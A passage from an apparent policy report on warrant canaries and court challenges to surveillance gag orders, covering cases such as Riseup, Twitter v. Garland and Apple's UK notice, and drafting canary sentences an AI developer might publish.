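When a reporting band starts at zero, readers cannot tell whether a company has ever received a secret demand. Some companies therefore state at regular intervals that they have received none, and stop if that is no longer true. This statement is called a warrant canary, after the birds that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it harmed the miners. In 2002, after Congress had widened the FBI's power to obtain borrowers' records, some American librarians put up signs that said the FBI had not been there and told visitors to watch for the sign's removal. The storage company rsync.net published the first commercial canary in 2006.

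### Wording, date and signature

A company first decides what to deny. Sayari, which sells data on firms' owners and trading partners, makes ten statements in its *Warrant Canary* (2026). It denies having received any NSLs or FISA orders for customer data. It also denies giving any agency standing access to its databases or weakening its encryption under government compulsion. One statement covers "informal requests" to share customer data, which would not appear in a table of legal orders. Lawyers review the text every quarter, and all ten statements carry the qualification "to the best of our knowledge".

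The company then sets a date and a renewal interval. Sayari's canary describes the company's position on 30 June 2026 and is valid for 90 days, so it expires on 28 September, two days before the quarter ends. An expiry date has a legal advantage because the canary lapses if the company does nothing. The company would have to delete a permanent statement from its website, and a court might more readily treat a deletion as a disclosure than a lapse.

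Readers also need some assurance that the statement is genuine and recent. Riseup, a collective that provides email for activists, signs its *Canary Statement* with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Riseup also links to a recent news article, which shows that it did not sign the statement months in advance. The canary due on 1 November 2026 links to an election article from that month and was signed late on 2 November, so a missed deadline does not always mean that something is wrong.

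In 2014 the storage company SpiderOak added another protection by requiring three people in different places to sign its canary. A government that wanted the company to keep publishing a false canary would have needed all three signatures.

A canary with a valid signature can still be false, for example if the signer does not know about an order. Under the FBI's gag, a company may tell its lawyer and the staff needed to comply, but a communications manager who signs the canary is probably neither. If the lawyer says nothing, the manager will sign a false statement in good faith. If the lawyer tells the manager not to sign, the manager can guess why. It is safer to let the lawyer who receives the orders decide whether the canary is signed.

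First Look Media, then the parent company of The Intercept, said in advance that it would renew its canary monthly and stop if it received a secret demand with a gag (The Intercept, 2015). It also released AutoCanary, free software for writing and managing these statements. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* recommends a slower schedule, with at least a few months between the period covered and publication, so that a company has time to ask a court whether it must publish a false statement.

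### Silence and compelled lies

A gag applies only once an order arrives, so before then a company can truthfully say that it has received none. The argument for letting the canary lapse afterwards is that the government may be able to make a company keep quiet about an order, but continuing the canary would mean making the company publish a statement that both know to be false.

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech. American courts have sometimes allowed compelled commercial statements, such as health warnings on cigarette packets, but EFF says those cases tend to require at least that the statements be true. When it helped launch a project to monitor canaries, EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech. Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* quotes appeals judge Robert Sack on why the difference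 between forbidding speech and compelling it matters. He doubted that Galileo's dispute with the Church would be as infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of forcing him to say that the sun moves around it.

Wexler (2014) argues in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* that a court should apply strict scrutiny to a compelled canary. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored means of serving it. Wexler thinks the government would struggle to show narrow tailoring because it already lets companies report demands in bands, and could let a canary publisher do the same. The government could answer that a change from "none" to "0-249" would reveal the order. That answer is good on the facts, but the government would still be asking a judge to approve a false statement.

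Prosecutors might not need to ask for one, because they could wait for the canary to lapse and then charge the company with disclosing the order. The company has told readers in advance what its silence will mean, so the silence works much like an agreed code word. Sayari warns on its page that expiry without renewal "may indicate" that one of the statements there no longer holds. The warning helps customers interpret a lapse, but it would also help a prosecutor prove that the company meant to tell them something.

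Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted expected letting a canary lapse to have much the same legal consequences as openly announcing the demand. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) wrote in *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries* that courts "generally aren't impressed by this sort of thing" and that he could imagine a secret warrant that forbade the recipient to trigger its canary.

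Defenders can reply that such a warrant would amount to forcing the company to lie. This is convincing for a canary that expires, because the company can prevent a lapse only by signing a new, false statement. It is less convincing for a permanent web page, which the government could order the company to leave unchanged.

No public ruling has settled whether the government can compel a company to lie about an order it has received. Twitter came closest with an unsuccessful lawsuit, filed in 2014 after the government told it that it could not even report having received zero national-security demands. But as Just Security pointed out, that case concerned a company's right to report truthfully that it had received no orders, so it would not have decided the question of compelled lies. A reader commenting on Schneier (2016), *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, argued that prosecuting a company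 for its canary would be counterproductive, since the government could hardly do so without revealing the order.

If a company receives a demand with a gag order, EFF advises it to seek a court ruling before letting its canary lapse. This might be expensive for a small company, and the ruling could remain sealed.

Australia bans some canaries. A 2015 law makes it an offence to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant, which agencies need before they search a journalist's communications records for a source. A company would therefore break the law by truthfully saying that it had never received one. A 1995 law has a similar ban for interception warrants. Neither ban covers the technical assistance notices described earlier, and the rules on those notices let companies publish total numbers, so an AI company could probably report a total of zero. In Britain,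 a company that let a canary lapse while under a technical capability notice could not rely on the First Amendment.

### Signals without a sentence

A company can also signal a secret demand through its actions. In 2013 Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, an email service he had advertised as secure against secret monitoring, after the government ordered him to hand over customer data. He posted a message saying that the law prevented him from explaining why. Journalists soon guessed that he had received a secret demand, but Wexler notes that they could not tell which legal authority the government had used.

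Wexler expects companies to build more of these signals into their products, and calls the practice "disclosure by design". For example, a service might automatically notify users whenever anybody opens their stored data. A company that received a secret order would have to let the notification go out or turn notifications off first. A user could detect whether they had been turned off by hiring an outsider to request the data regularly and check that notifications still arrived. This might help the people who asked a chatbot about the leaked defence document, but they would have to trust the developer to run the system honestly, as they would with a written canary.

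In October 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported a signal that used coded payments. Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) describes the report and prints the companies' replies. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's government and military under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth $1.2 billion. Leaked finance ministry documents reportedly required each company to pay Israel a particular sum if it had given Israeli data to foreign investigators.

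The amount would identify the country by its telephone code. A demand from the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Denmark (+45) would mean 4,500. If a gag barred the company from hinting at the country, it would pay 100,000.

Google denied the accusations and called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". It added that a request for proposals does not reflect a final contract, which leaves open whether Israel asked for the payments in its tender. Amazon said it had no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders".

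If the clause worked as reported, the legal argument for canaries would not protect it. A judge could forbid the payment without making anybody lie, since withholding a payment is not a false statement. The arrangement would also do little for the public. Israel would learn about a foreign demand for its data, but customers with less bargaining power would not learn about demands for theirs.

### Saying "none" under section 1874

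Section 1874 restricts only companies under a secrecy duty, so a company that has never received an NSL or FISA demand can say "none". Once it receives one, it can report the number only in the permitted bands.

EFF infers that any company publishing a band has received at least one demand, since it would otherwise have no reason to follow the government's formula. The inference is fairly strong when a company changes its practice. Pinterest reported "National security: 0" every quarter from July 2013, then switched in 2015 to half-yearly figures of 0-249. The inference is much weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, because a cautious company might adopt bands before it receives any demands so that the first one causes no visible change.

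Automattic shows how much a company can disclose by reporting ranges only when it has to. Its table covers 31 half-years from 2010 to June 2025, and 26 of the entries are "None". The entry for the second half of 2016 is 0-249, with "None" on either side, so readers can infer that at least one demand arrived in that period. Ranges for some earlier periods start at one or two. Those minimums add up to five, the same as the number of NSLs whose gags Automattic said in 2017 it had got lifted.

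The table also shows that an order need not end a canary permanently. Automattic went back to reporting "None" in 2017, and again in 2020 after another half-year in which it reported a band. It could do this because it makes a separate statement for each period. A company that had written "we have never received a national security letter" could not truthfully repeat that statement after receiving one.

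### Apple, Reddit and Riseup

Apple published the best-known early canary in November 2013, stating that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The statement was missing from its next two transparency reports. In September 2014 the press noticed and speculated that Apple had received a secret order, but Wexler thinks this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the reports' format.

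Reddit dropped its canary from the transparency report it published in March 2016. Internet searches for "warrant canary" rose roughly tenfold within a month, according to EFF. But the public could not tell from the removal whether an order had caused it, let alone what kind.

The public did eventually find out what had happened at Riseup, many of whose users were activists with reason to fear political surveillance. Its canary denied, among other things, secret subpoenas, backdoors, requests for backdoors and any disclosure of users' messages to a third party. Riseup was supposed to renew the canary about once a quarter, but The Intercept (2016) reported that it was overdue by late November 2016.

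The following February, Riseup (2017) disclosed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants after exhausting its legal options. One concerned the contact address of a gang that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and the other an account used for ransomware. A gag order had prevented Riseup from mentioning the warrants or renewing the canary.

Riseup's canary had correctly indicated a secret order, but users had drawn the wrong conclusion about how serious it was. Riseup decided that the canary's broad wording had only frightened people unnecessarily. In the current version, Riseup confirms that it controls its own infrastructure, has kept its encryption keys private and has not had to modify its systems to let a third party in. The canary no longer mentions gag orders, FISA orders or NSLs. Riseup could probably still publish it after receiving warrants like the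 two from 2016, or even a more worrying demand for one activist's mailbox.

Several organisations, including EFF and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, started Canary Watch in 2015 to make canaries easier to follow. The project began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 a year later. Some were updated daily and others annually, and they were published as plain text, PDFs or images. Companies often moved their canaries to new addresses or renewed them days or weeks late. Some canaries disappeared and later came back unchanged. The project dealt with many false alarms, and the lack of a common format made automatic monitoring difficult.

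Canary Watch stopped accepting or checking canaries in May 2016. Its members said that no court order or government request had caused the closure, and that the project had achieved its goals. They took the rapid spread of the news about Reddit as a sign that people online could monitor canaries without them. That was optimistic, since most canary publishers were less well known than Reddit. A later attempt to standardise and automate canaries also achieved little. According to NLnet's *Canarytail* page, the fund approved a project starting in December 2021, but the planned work did not take place.

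### How much a lapse tells a reader

A reader who sees a lapse has to weigh two explanations, a secret order and ordinary forgetfulness. The answer depends on how common each is. Suppose that a company has a 2% chance of receiving a relevant secret order in any quarter. Suppose also that a company that receives one lets its canary lapse 70% of the time, and that other companies forget to renew 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow. Among 10,000 companies in one quarter, the results would be:

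| | Canary lapses | Canary renewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an order | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Received no order | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Of the 630 lapses, 140 follow an order. A lapse therefore raises the chance that a company has received an order from 2% to about 22%, but forgetfulness is still the more likely cause. A renewed canary lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.6%, since only 60 of the 9,370 companies that renewed have received an order and are publishing a false statement.

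Companies can make their canaries much more informative by renewing them reliably. If they forgot only 0.5% of the time, there would be 49 accidental lapses instead of 490, and the chance that a lapse was due to an order would rise to 74%. Readers can get some of the same benefit by waiting. If four-fifths of the companies that forgot renewed within two weeks and none of those that had received orders did, 238 canaries would still be missing, 59% of them because of an order. Readers can also ask the company, which can sign a new statement if it simply forgot.

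Broad wording has the opposite effect. Suppose only one in ten of these orders is the kind a reader fears, and the rest concern ordinary crimes such as the extortion in Riseup's case. Then only 14 of the 630 lapses, or about 2%, would be worth worrying about.

### Canary sentences for an AI developer

No AI developer appears to publish a warrant canary. Users of Venice, a service that offers private access to AI models, have asked for one in a post on its feedback board titled *Warrant Canary*, which is marked "Backlog".

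The post includes a draft written by a DeepSeek model, which shows how easy it is to promise too much in a canary. It says that Venice has "never provided user data to any third party, including governments". A single ordinary warrant could force Venice to withdraw that statement permanently. The draft also tells users to assume a legal ban if Venice fails to update it within 30 days, so an employee who forgot the update could cause a panic. The draft would not cover a demand to change a model's answers.

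A developer that wanted to cover all three test cases would need a separate sentence for each. The sentence on training might read:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, no government ordered or asked us, or to our knowledge any contractor that prepares our training data, to change what our models say about an election, a public official or a government policy.

A developer that had received the ministry's letter about the referendum could not honestly sign this statement. A vaguer promise, such as "we do not let governments influence our models", would be nearly useless. Taken literally, it would be false from the start, because developers already change their models to comply with published laws. The company's lawyers could make it true by reading it narrowly, but they might then find a reading that the letter did not contradict.

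Contractors are harder to deal with. If the ministry paid an outside firm that writes sample answers for the developer, the developer might not know. The draft sentence mentions contractors for this reason, but the developer would have to question them every quarter, and a contractor under a gag order could not answer freely.

For access, the developer could write:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, no government demanded that we, or to our knowledge our cloud providers, identify users by what they had typed.

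This canary covers the search for people who asked about the leaked defence document. It is narrower than a traditional canary because gags often accompany ordinary police requests, so a large AI company could hardly deny having received a gag. It mentions cloud providers because the government might serve an order on the data centre that holds the conversations instead of on the developer.

The sentence could still cause a problem if the developer had already received a different kind of FISA order during the quarter. Section 1874 would let the developer report only a band for that order, and denying that any demand was a search by prompt would reveal more about the order than the band does. A cautious lawyer might therefore withdraw the sentence even though it was true, and readers would then suspect a search that had never happened.

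The danger is greater for a company that writes "never" instead of naming a period. If companies each had a 2% chance of receiving an order every quarter, about a third would receive at least one within five years. Those companies could not honestly restore the "never" statement after removing it, so readers would have no warning of a second order.

A sentence on deployment would cover requests as well as orders:

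> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, no official asked us, in writing or in conversation, to delay, limit or withdraw a release, apart from the requests we have published.

The developer that receives a call about its hospital-hacking model is usually free to disclose the call. A canary might still be useful to a company that does not want to accuse officials in public, since leaving out a sentence is less confrontational than issuing a press release. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, did something similar in February 2024 when it removed the canary from its website. In a note attached to the change, the foundation said it had received a "voluntary enquiry from a state authority" that came with a requirement for confidentiality.

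Companies could interpret the wording differently. If a government tester remarks that another two weeks would be useful, one company might count that as a request and another as technical advice. Readers might also learn of a delay only after it had ended. Suppose an official telephones on 3 July, nine days before the planned launch, and the developer agrees to wait two months. It would release the model on about 12 September, but readers could not notice the missing sentence until October.

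## Challenging a gag order in court

A warrant canary leaves the gag order in force. A developer that wants to tell its users directly about a secret demand has to persuade a judge to lift or narrow the gag. It can also ask a judge to cancel the demand, but the legal test is different. The U.S. Code lets a court set aside an NSL if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful", whereas the gag depends on what might happen if the demand became public. A company can therefore lose its challenge to the demand and still win the right to disclose it.

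### Starting a challenge

A gag attached to a national security letter is the easiest to contest because the company only has to object. The government must then go to a federal district court within 30 days, and a senior official must certify specific facts showing why disclosure may cause harm. The company can also file its own petition. Either way, the government has to justify the gag, but the company's lawyer may have to answer secret evidence knowing only its outline.

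A company challenging a gag order under section 2705(b) has to do so in the court that issued it. Prosecutors obtain these orders without the company present, often from a magistrate judge. The Stored Communications Act sets out no procedure or timetable for a challenge, so the company files an ordinary motion to vacate or modify the order, usually under seal. If the company raises a First Amendment objection, prosecutors must defend the gag order, though they may show the supporting facts to the judge alone.

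Someone who receives a foreign-intelligence demand petitions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. For a Section 702 directive, the statute gives the judge five days for an initial review and 30 days for a full decision, with extensions. The company must show that the directive is unlawful. Even a lawyer with the required security clearance may not see everything the government files. The losing side can appeal to a special review court and then to the Supreme Court. Yahoo lost such a challenge in 2008, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the challenger until 2013.

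### What NSL recipients won

The rule that the government must go to court within 30 days came from a lawsuit. In February 2004 the FBI sent an NSL to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet-access company in New York. The gag was permanent and the law gave him no way to contest it, so he sued under the name John Doe. During the case, Congress added judicial review but told judges to treat a senior official's certification of harm as conclusive unless it was made in bad faith.

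In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, struck down that instruction. It read the statute as covering only harms related to an investigation of terrorism or spying. It also held that the government, not the recipient, had to start the court case, and suggested that the FBI could do this by inviting recipients to object and going to court if they did. Congress added a similar procedure to the statute in 2015.

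Merrill waited much longer. The FBI gave up its demand for the records in 2006, but he could not say that he was John Doe until 2010, and a judge lifted the rest of the gag five years after that. The public could then read the FBI's list of what it had wanted, which included a customer's web-browsing history and online purchases. The list was valuable because it showed how far beyond names and billing records the FBI had thought an NSL could reach, but it became public more than 11 years after the letter was issued.

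Two other recipients, the telephone company Credo Mobile and the internet-security company Cloudflare, challenged letters they received between 2011 and 2013. A district judge in San Francisco found the gag provisions unconstitutional in 2013. Congress then amended the provisions, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the new version. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that they were narrowly tailored to protecting national security.

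The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) later explained why the NSL gag had been upheld. The FBI must consider each recipient individually, the statute lists specific harms, and a company can ask a court whether the gag is still necessary. The FBI's assessment may take into account how many customers the recipient has, which ought to help a large AI developer. A target may well guess that an NSL concerns him if a provider with 50 customers announces it, but he would learn almost nothing from the same announcement by a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users.

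### Warrants, subpoenas and blanket gags

In April 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department to challenge section 2705(b) itself rather than a single order. The company had received 2,576 federal gag orders in 18 months, and 1,752 of them had no end date. In February 2017 a judge in Seattle allowed its free-speech claim to proceed. That October the department told its prosecutors to justify each gag order individually and, in most cases, to ask for no more than a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit.

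The case took 18 months and probably affected more people than any other challenge to gags, since the policy applied to thousands of future orders. But it ended without a ruling on whether indefinite gags are constitutional, and the department can rewrite its policy. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and it didn't make gags rare, as Meta's figures for 2025 show.

X, then called Twitter, contested a single gag order in early 2023. Jack Smith, the special counsel investigating Donald Trump, had obtained a warrant for messages on Trump's account and an order forbidding the company to tell Trump about it, according to the company's Supreme Court filing (X Corp., 2024). The company wanted Trump to have the chance to claim executive privilege, and argued that it should not have to hand over the data until the judge had ruled on the gag order. The judge refused to wait, and fined the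 company $350,000 when it produced the data three days late.

The appeals court in Washington upheld both the gag and the fine on 18 July 2023. By then about 180 days had passed, the gag's original length. The public learned of the warrant the following month, when the court released a redacted opinion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. A developer ordered to identify everyone who had asked about the leaked defence document could likewise contest the gag, but it could not count on warning those users before investigators obtained their conversations.

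X won a different case two years later. A court had issued an order that let prosecutors forbid disclosure of any subpoena in one investigation for a year if they decided that disclosure would risk one of the harms listed in the Stored Communications Act. Prosecutors attached the order to a subpoena for X users' records. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the same appeals court in Washington, held that the order did not comply with the Act, which requires the judge to make that decision.

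The ruling should affect many other cases, because the law firm ZwillGen's *Omnibus Nondisclosure Orders Challenged* (2024) had described such investigation-wide gags as increasingly common. It also made public whose records the government had wanted. Empower Oversight (2025), which represents whistleblowers, announced that the subpoena concerned two former FBI agents, one of whom had testified to Congress about alleged misconduct at the bureau. People are more likely to worry about abuse when the target is a critic of the agency, but they cannot raise that concern if the subpoena is secret.

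Prosecutors may still be able to get blanket gag orders by giving the judge more evidence. According to Paul Weiss' *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act*, the judge's findings must match the "breadth and variety" of subpoenas that the order could cover. The DC Circuit was sceptical of open-ended orders covering future subpoenas but did not base its decision on that concern.

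### Twitter's two-page report

On 1 April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft transparency report about the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to publish the exact numbers of NSLs and FISA orders it had received, including zeros, or at least ranges much narrower than those the government had just offered other companies. One set of ranges would have started at 1–24. The draft named no targets and described no individual demand.

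The FBI replied five months later that the figures were classified. Twitter could say that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users was affected, but could not give a number. The company sued in October 2014.

The government nearly lost the case in 2017, when the district judge applied strict scrutiny and held that the FBI's evidence, including a classified declaration, did not justify the redactions. She also ordered the government to proceed with security clearances for two of Twitter's outside lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed his background check, but the FBI still refused to show him the classified papers. An official wrote that helping a private company sue the government did not give Rubin a "need to know".

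After the government submitted more detailed classified declarations, the judge changed her mind and ruled in its favor in 2020. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 6 March 2023, almost nine years after Twitter had sent in its draft, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2024.

The appeals court's public explanation draws on a declaration by Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official. He argued that exact figures would show adversaries whether surveillance on Twitter was rising or falling, whether the government was collecting messages or only records, and whether it had used a particular kind of order there. He said a terrorist could then move from a closely watched service to a safer one. He added that other companies would demand the same freedom to publish, and their combined figures would give adversaries a comprehensive picture.

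The argument is plausible for recent figures and for a small service, but it seems weaker for six months of totals that were nearly a decade old. The district judge found that disclosure could cause grave harm even years later, for reasons given in the classified declarations. The appeals court wrote that its analysis depended "principally" on that material. One of the three judges, Lawrence VanDyke, thought the public declarations were enough to decide the case, so readers can assess his reasoning more fully than the majority's.

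Strict scrutiny usually works because the challenger can test the government's claims and look for a less restrictive alternative. Twitter could not do so here. Rubin could argue that ranges of 25 were safe, but he could not know whether the classified papers contained an example that proved him wrong or one that did not support the FBI's conclusion. The court answered that the unclassified versions gave him enough information, and that the Constitution does not entitle a company to secret evidence merely because it has sued.

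### Why the court refused the *Freedman* safeguards

Twitter also argued that the procedure was unfair. It relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor may block speech in advance only for a short, fixed period before a court reviews the decision, that the court must rule promptly, and that the censor must bring the case and prove it. The justices worried that a cinema owner would not pay for a long lawsuit over one film, which would make the censor's decision final in practice.

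The Second Circuit had applied these safeguards to NSL gags in *Doe v. Mukasey*. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply them to Twitter's report, mainly because Twitter learned about the orders only by receiving them from the government, whereas a film-maker creates the film.

The appeals court compared this with two earlier Supreme Court cases. In one, the Supreme Court let a judge stop a newspaper from publishing documents it had obtained from its opponent in a lawsuit. In the other, it held that a state could not stop a grand jury witness from repeating his own testimony after the grand jury's term ended, since this was information he had "acquired on his own", but it left in place a ban on revealing what other witnesses had said. The appeals court treated Twitter's figures as information that could be kept confidential, like the newspaper's documents and the other witnesses' testimony.

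The court also thought that Twitter had received enough protection in practice. The FBI had met the company to discuss the draft, the government had carried the burden of proof, and Twitter had "no apparent difficulty" filing a lawsuit. That describes Twitter fairly, since it had a large legal budget, but a start-up with one lawyer is closer to the cinema owner in *Freedman*.

EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the result "prior restraint lite", meaning weaker protection for people who want to talk about their part in government investigations. It argued that the court had hardly explained why a government that controls discussion of its own secret work would be less likely to overreach than a film censorship board. The critics have the better argument on this point. The origin of the information may explain the government's interest in keeping it secret, but an agency has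 at least as much reason to hide its own mistakes as a censor has to ban somebody else's film.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem to, because the NSL statute has provided the safeguards anyway since 2015, as the Ninth Circuit found in 2017. The 2023 ruling matters most to a company that wants to publish more than the reporting bands allow, because the company may have to file the lawsuit itself and wait however long the case takes.

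### Apple's notice in Britain

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud backups. The reported order was a technical capability notice, and it affected Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that month and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

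The Home Office first asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep everything about the case secret. In early March it asked the judges to leave the hearing off the public list, which would have hidden that a hearing was taking place. According to the tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges considered this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. They published the date, the case number and their own names, but not the parties' names. Ten media organisations, several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress then wrote to the tribunal to argue for openness.

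On 7 April the tribunal ruled that the public could know the "bare details" of the case, namely that Apple was suing the home secretary over her power to issue such notices. The judges ruled against her even though they said they had to accept her view of the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Their full reasons remain in a private judgment.

In August 2025, while Apple's case was pending, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the press reported a new order limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim that month because of a "change in circumstances", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Separate claims by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals continued.

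The judges planned to hear those claims on "assumed facts", a method in which a court decides in public what the law would be if a reported notice existed, without anyone having to admit that it does. Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* called the government's refusal to confirm the notice "unsupportable". A member of the public had also asked the Home Office for information about the notice. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by Britain's regulator for records requests, held in February that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it had any such information.

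Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and the hearing in September had three parts. The public could attend the first, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple's lawyers had to leave for the third. Jason Beer, a barrister appointed by the tribunal, argued for whoever was excluded. Twitter had no such advocate when American judges read the FBI's classified declarations. Beer could challenge the secret evidence directly, but an appointed barrister cannot easily ask Apple whether the government's technical claims are correct.

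On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) says that no court or tribunal had previously confirmed the existence of such a notice, or of any specific surveillance-related order, against the government's wishes.

The government lost mainly because officials appeared to have talked to the press. The Times had cited "Home Office sources", and the Financial Times had quoted senior British officials on the dispute. A Home Office witness said an investigation had found no government source, but gave no details of the investigation (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. The government had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president, though two members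 of Congress said it had forbidden the company to discuss the matter with Congress. According to Crane's summary of the ruling, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026), anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

The home secretary had also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm. The difference in evidence may explain why Apple won under a deferential test while Twitter lost under strict scrutiny. American officials kept submitting more detailed evidence until the judge accepted it, whereas the Home Office relied on a statement prepared for the earlier hearing. British judges had also become warier. Keenan and Basri describe a 2025 case in which MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, turned out to have given a court false evidence.

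A government spokesperson acknowledged the notice after the ruling. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This was more than ministers had said in almost two years, but the text of the notice is still secret. The tribunal accepted that publishing its contents would damage national security, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

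Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The main hearing, once planned for early 2026, should now take place in the first half of 2027, and part of it will be closed to the public. British customers still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection.

### What the public has gained

| Challenge | Began | Main outcome | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill's NSL | 2004 | Government must start the court review (2008) | His name in 2010; the FBI's list in 2015 |
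| Credo Mobile and Cloudflare | 2011–2013 | Amended NSL gag upheld (2017) | The companies' names in 2016 and 2017 |
| Twitter's totals | 2014 | Redactions upheld (2023) | None of the figures |
| Microsoft's suit | 2016 | One-year policy (2017) | How many gags it had received |
| Trump warrant | 2023 | Gag upheld (2023) | The warrant, about seven months later |
| Blanket gag on X | 2024 | Order struck down (2025) | Whose records prosecutors wanted |
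| Apple's notice | 2025 | Existence confirmed (2026) | An official acknowledgement, but not the text |

Litigation has improved the rules for later recipients more than it has informed the public about current demands. Merrill's case gave every NSL recipient a simple way to object, and Microsoft's put an end date on most federal gags. No court in these cases published the text of a demand while the government was still enforcing it. Apple's case came closest, but the tribunal confirmed only what newspapers had already reported. The tribunal's reasoning would do little to help a developer whose notice had not leaked, because official confirmation would then reveal new information.

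A lawsuit can reveal information before it is decided. When Microsoft sued, it disclosed how many gag orders it had received. Journalists inferred from the listing of an unnamed case in March 2025 that Apple's reported challenge was probably real. A government that fears this attention can withdraw the demand or settle, which may leave the company with no case to pursue.

Congress could change the American rules more quickly than the courts could. The House passed the NDO Fairness Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but the Senate did not. The act would have required judges to explain section 2705(b) gags in writing and limited how long each one could last. H.R. 7901, the 2026 bill, would let companies publish more detailed totals, including some of what the courts would not let Twitter reveal.

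### A gag on an order to alter a model

No court has ruled on a gag attached to a demand about training. Suppose an American agency classified its instruction to make a chatbot describe the disputed referendum as lawful, and ordered the developer not to disclose it. The gag would restrict speech because of its content, so a court following the Ninth Circuit would apply strict scrutiny. The agency would have to show a compelling interest, and it could hardly claim that national security depended on hiding official propaganda from voters. If the instruction was unlawful, the ban on classifying information to hide a violation of law would also count against the agency.

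The Ninth Circuit's distinction between information from the government and a speaker's own information would raise a new problem here. The developer learned of the instruction from the government, much as the recipient of an NSL learns of the letter. But the developer's own staff wrote the sample answers, fine-tuned the model and measured the change. The developer could argue that, like the grand jury witness repeating his own testimony, it may tell users how it trained its product even if it cannot say who asked it to.

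Government lawyers would reply that the new answers exist only because of the secret instruction, and that describing them would reveal the instruction. This argument is strongest for a document the developer produced solely to comply, and much weaker for the notes a company routinely publishes with a model update. If officials insisted on approving those notes before publication, they would be acting much like the film board in *Freedman*, and the developer would have a good argument for the full safeguards.

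In the surveillance example, by contrast, the gag would probably survive a challenge. If the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered a developer to give one suspected agent an altered chatbot, the government would have an obvious reason for secrecy, and the developer would have to contest the gag in the same secret court. A 2015 law requires officials to review the court's significant legal opinions for release, so the public might eventually see a redacted opinion showing that judges had allowed the government to alter a chatbot, with the developer and the suspect left unnamed.

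In its second claim in Britain, Apple disputes whether the Investigatory Powers Act can be used to regulate the security and privacy services that a company offers its customers. If the tribunal accepts that argument, an AI developer could use it against a notice that required changes to a chatbot's design. If the tribunal rejects it, the developer would have to show that the particular change was disproportionate, and might have to leave the room while the judges heard the government's reasons.

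In the access example, the gag order would be of a more familiar kind, issued under section 2705(b). The D.C. Circuit's 2025 ruling would help the developer insist that a judge, not the prosecutor, decide whether telling thousands of users about the search would cause harm. Prosecutors could argue that any of those users might be the leaker or might warn him, and a judge would probably accept that while the investigation was active. The developer would have a better chance of getting an end date for the order, after which it could tell the people whose only connection to the case was a question they had typed.

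An official who phones a developer to ask for a two-month delay does not impose a gag order, so the developer has nothing to challenge in court if it wants to disclose the call.

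## Giving auditors the right to look inside

Company statements, published counts, canaries and lawsuits all depend on the developer's willingness to speak. An audit right depends on it less because an outsider can inspect the developer's records, systems or models. The public may still learn little, since secrecy law can keep some files from the auditor, and the auditor may have promised not to discuss the rest.

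### Who can inspect a developer

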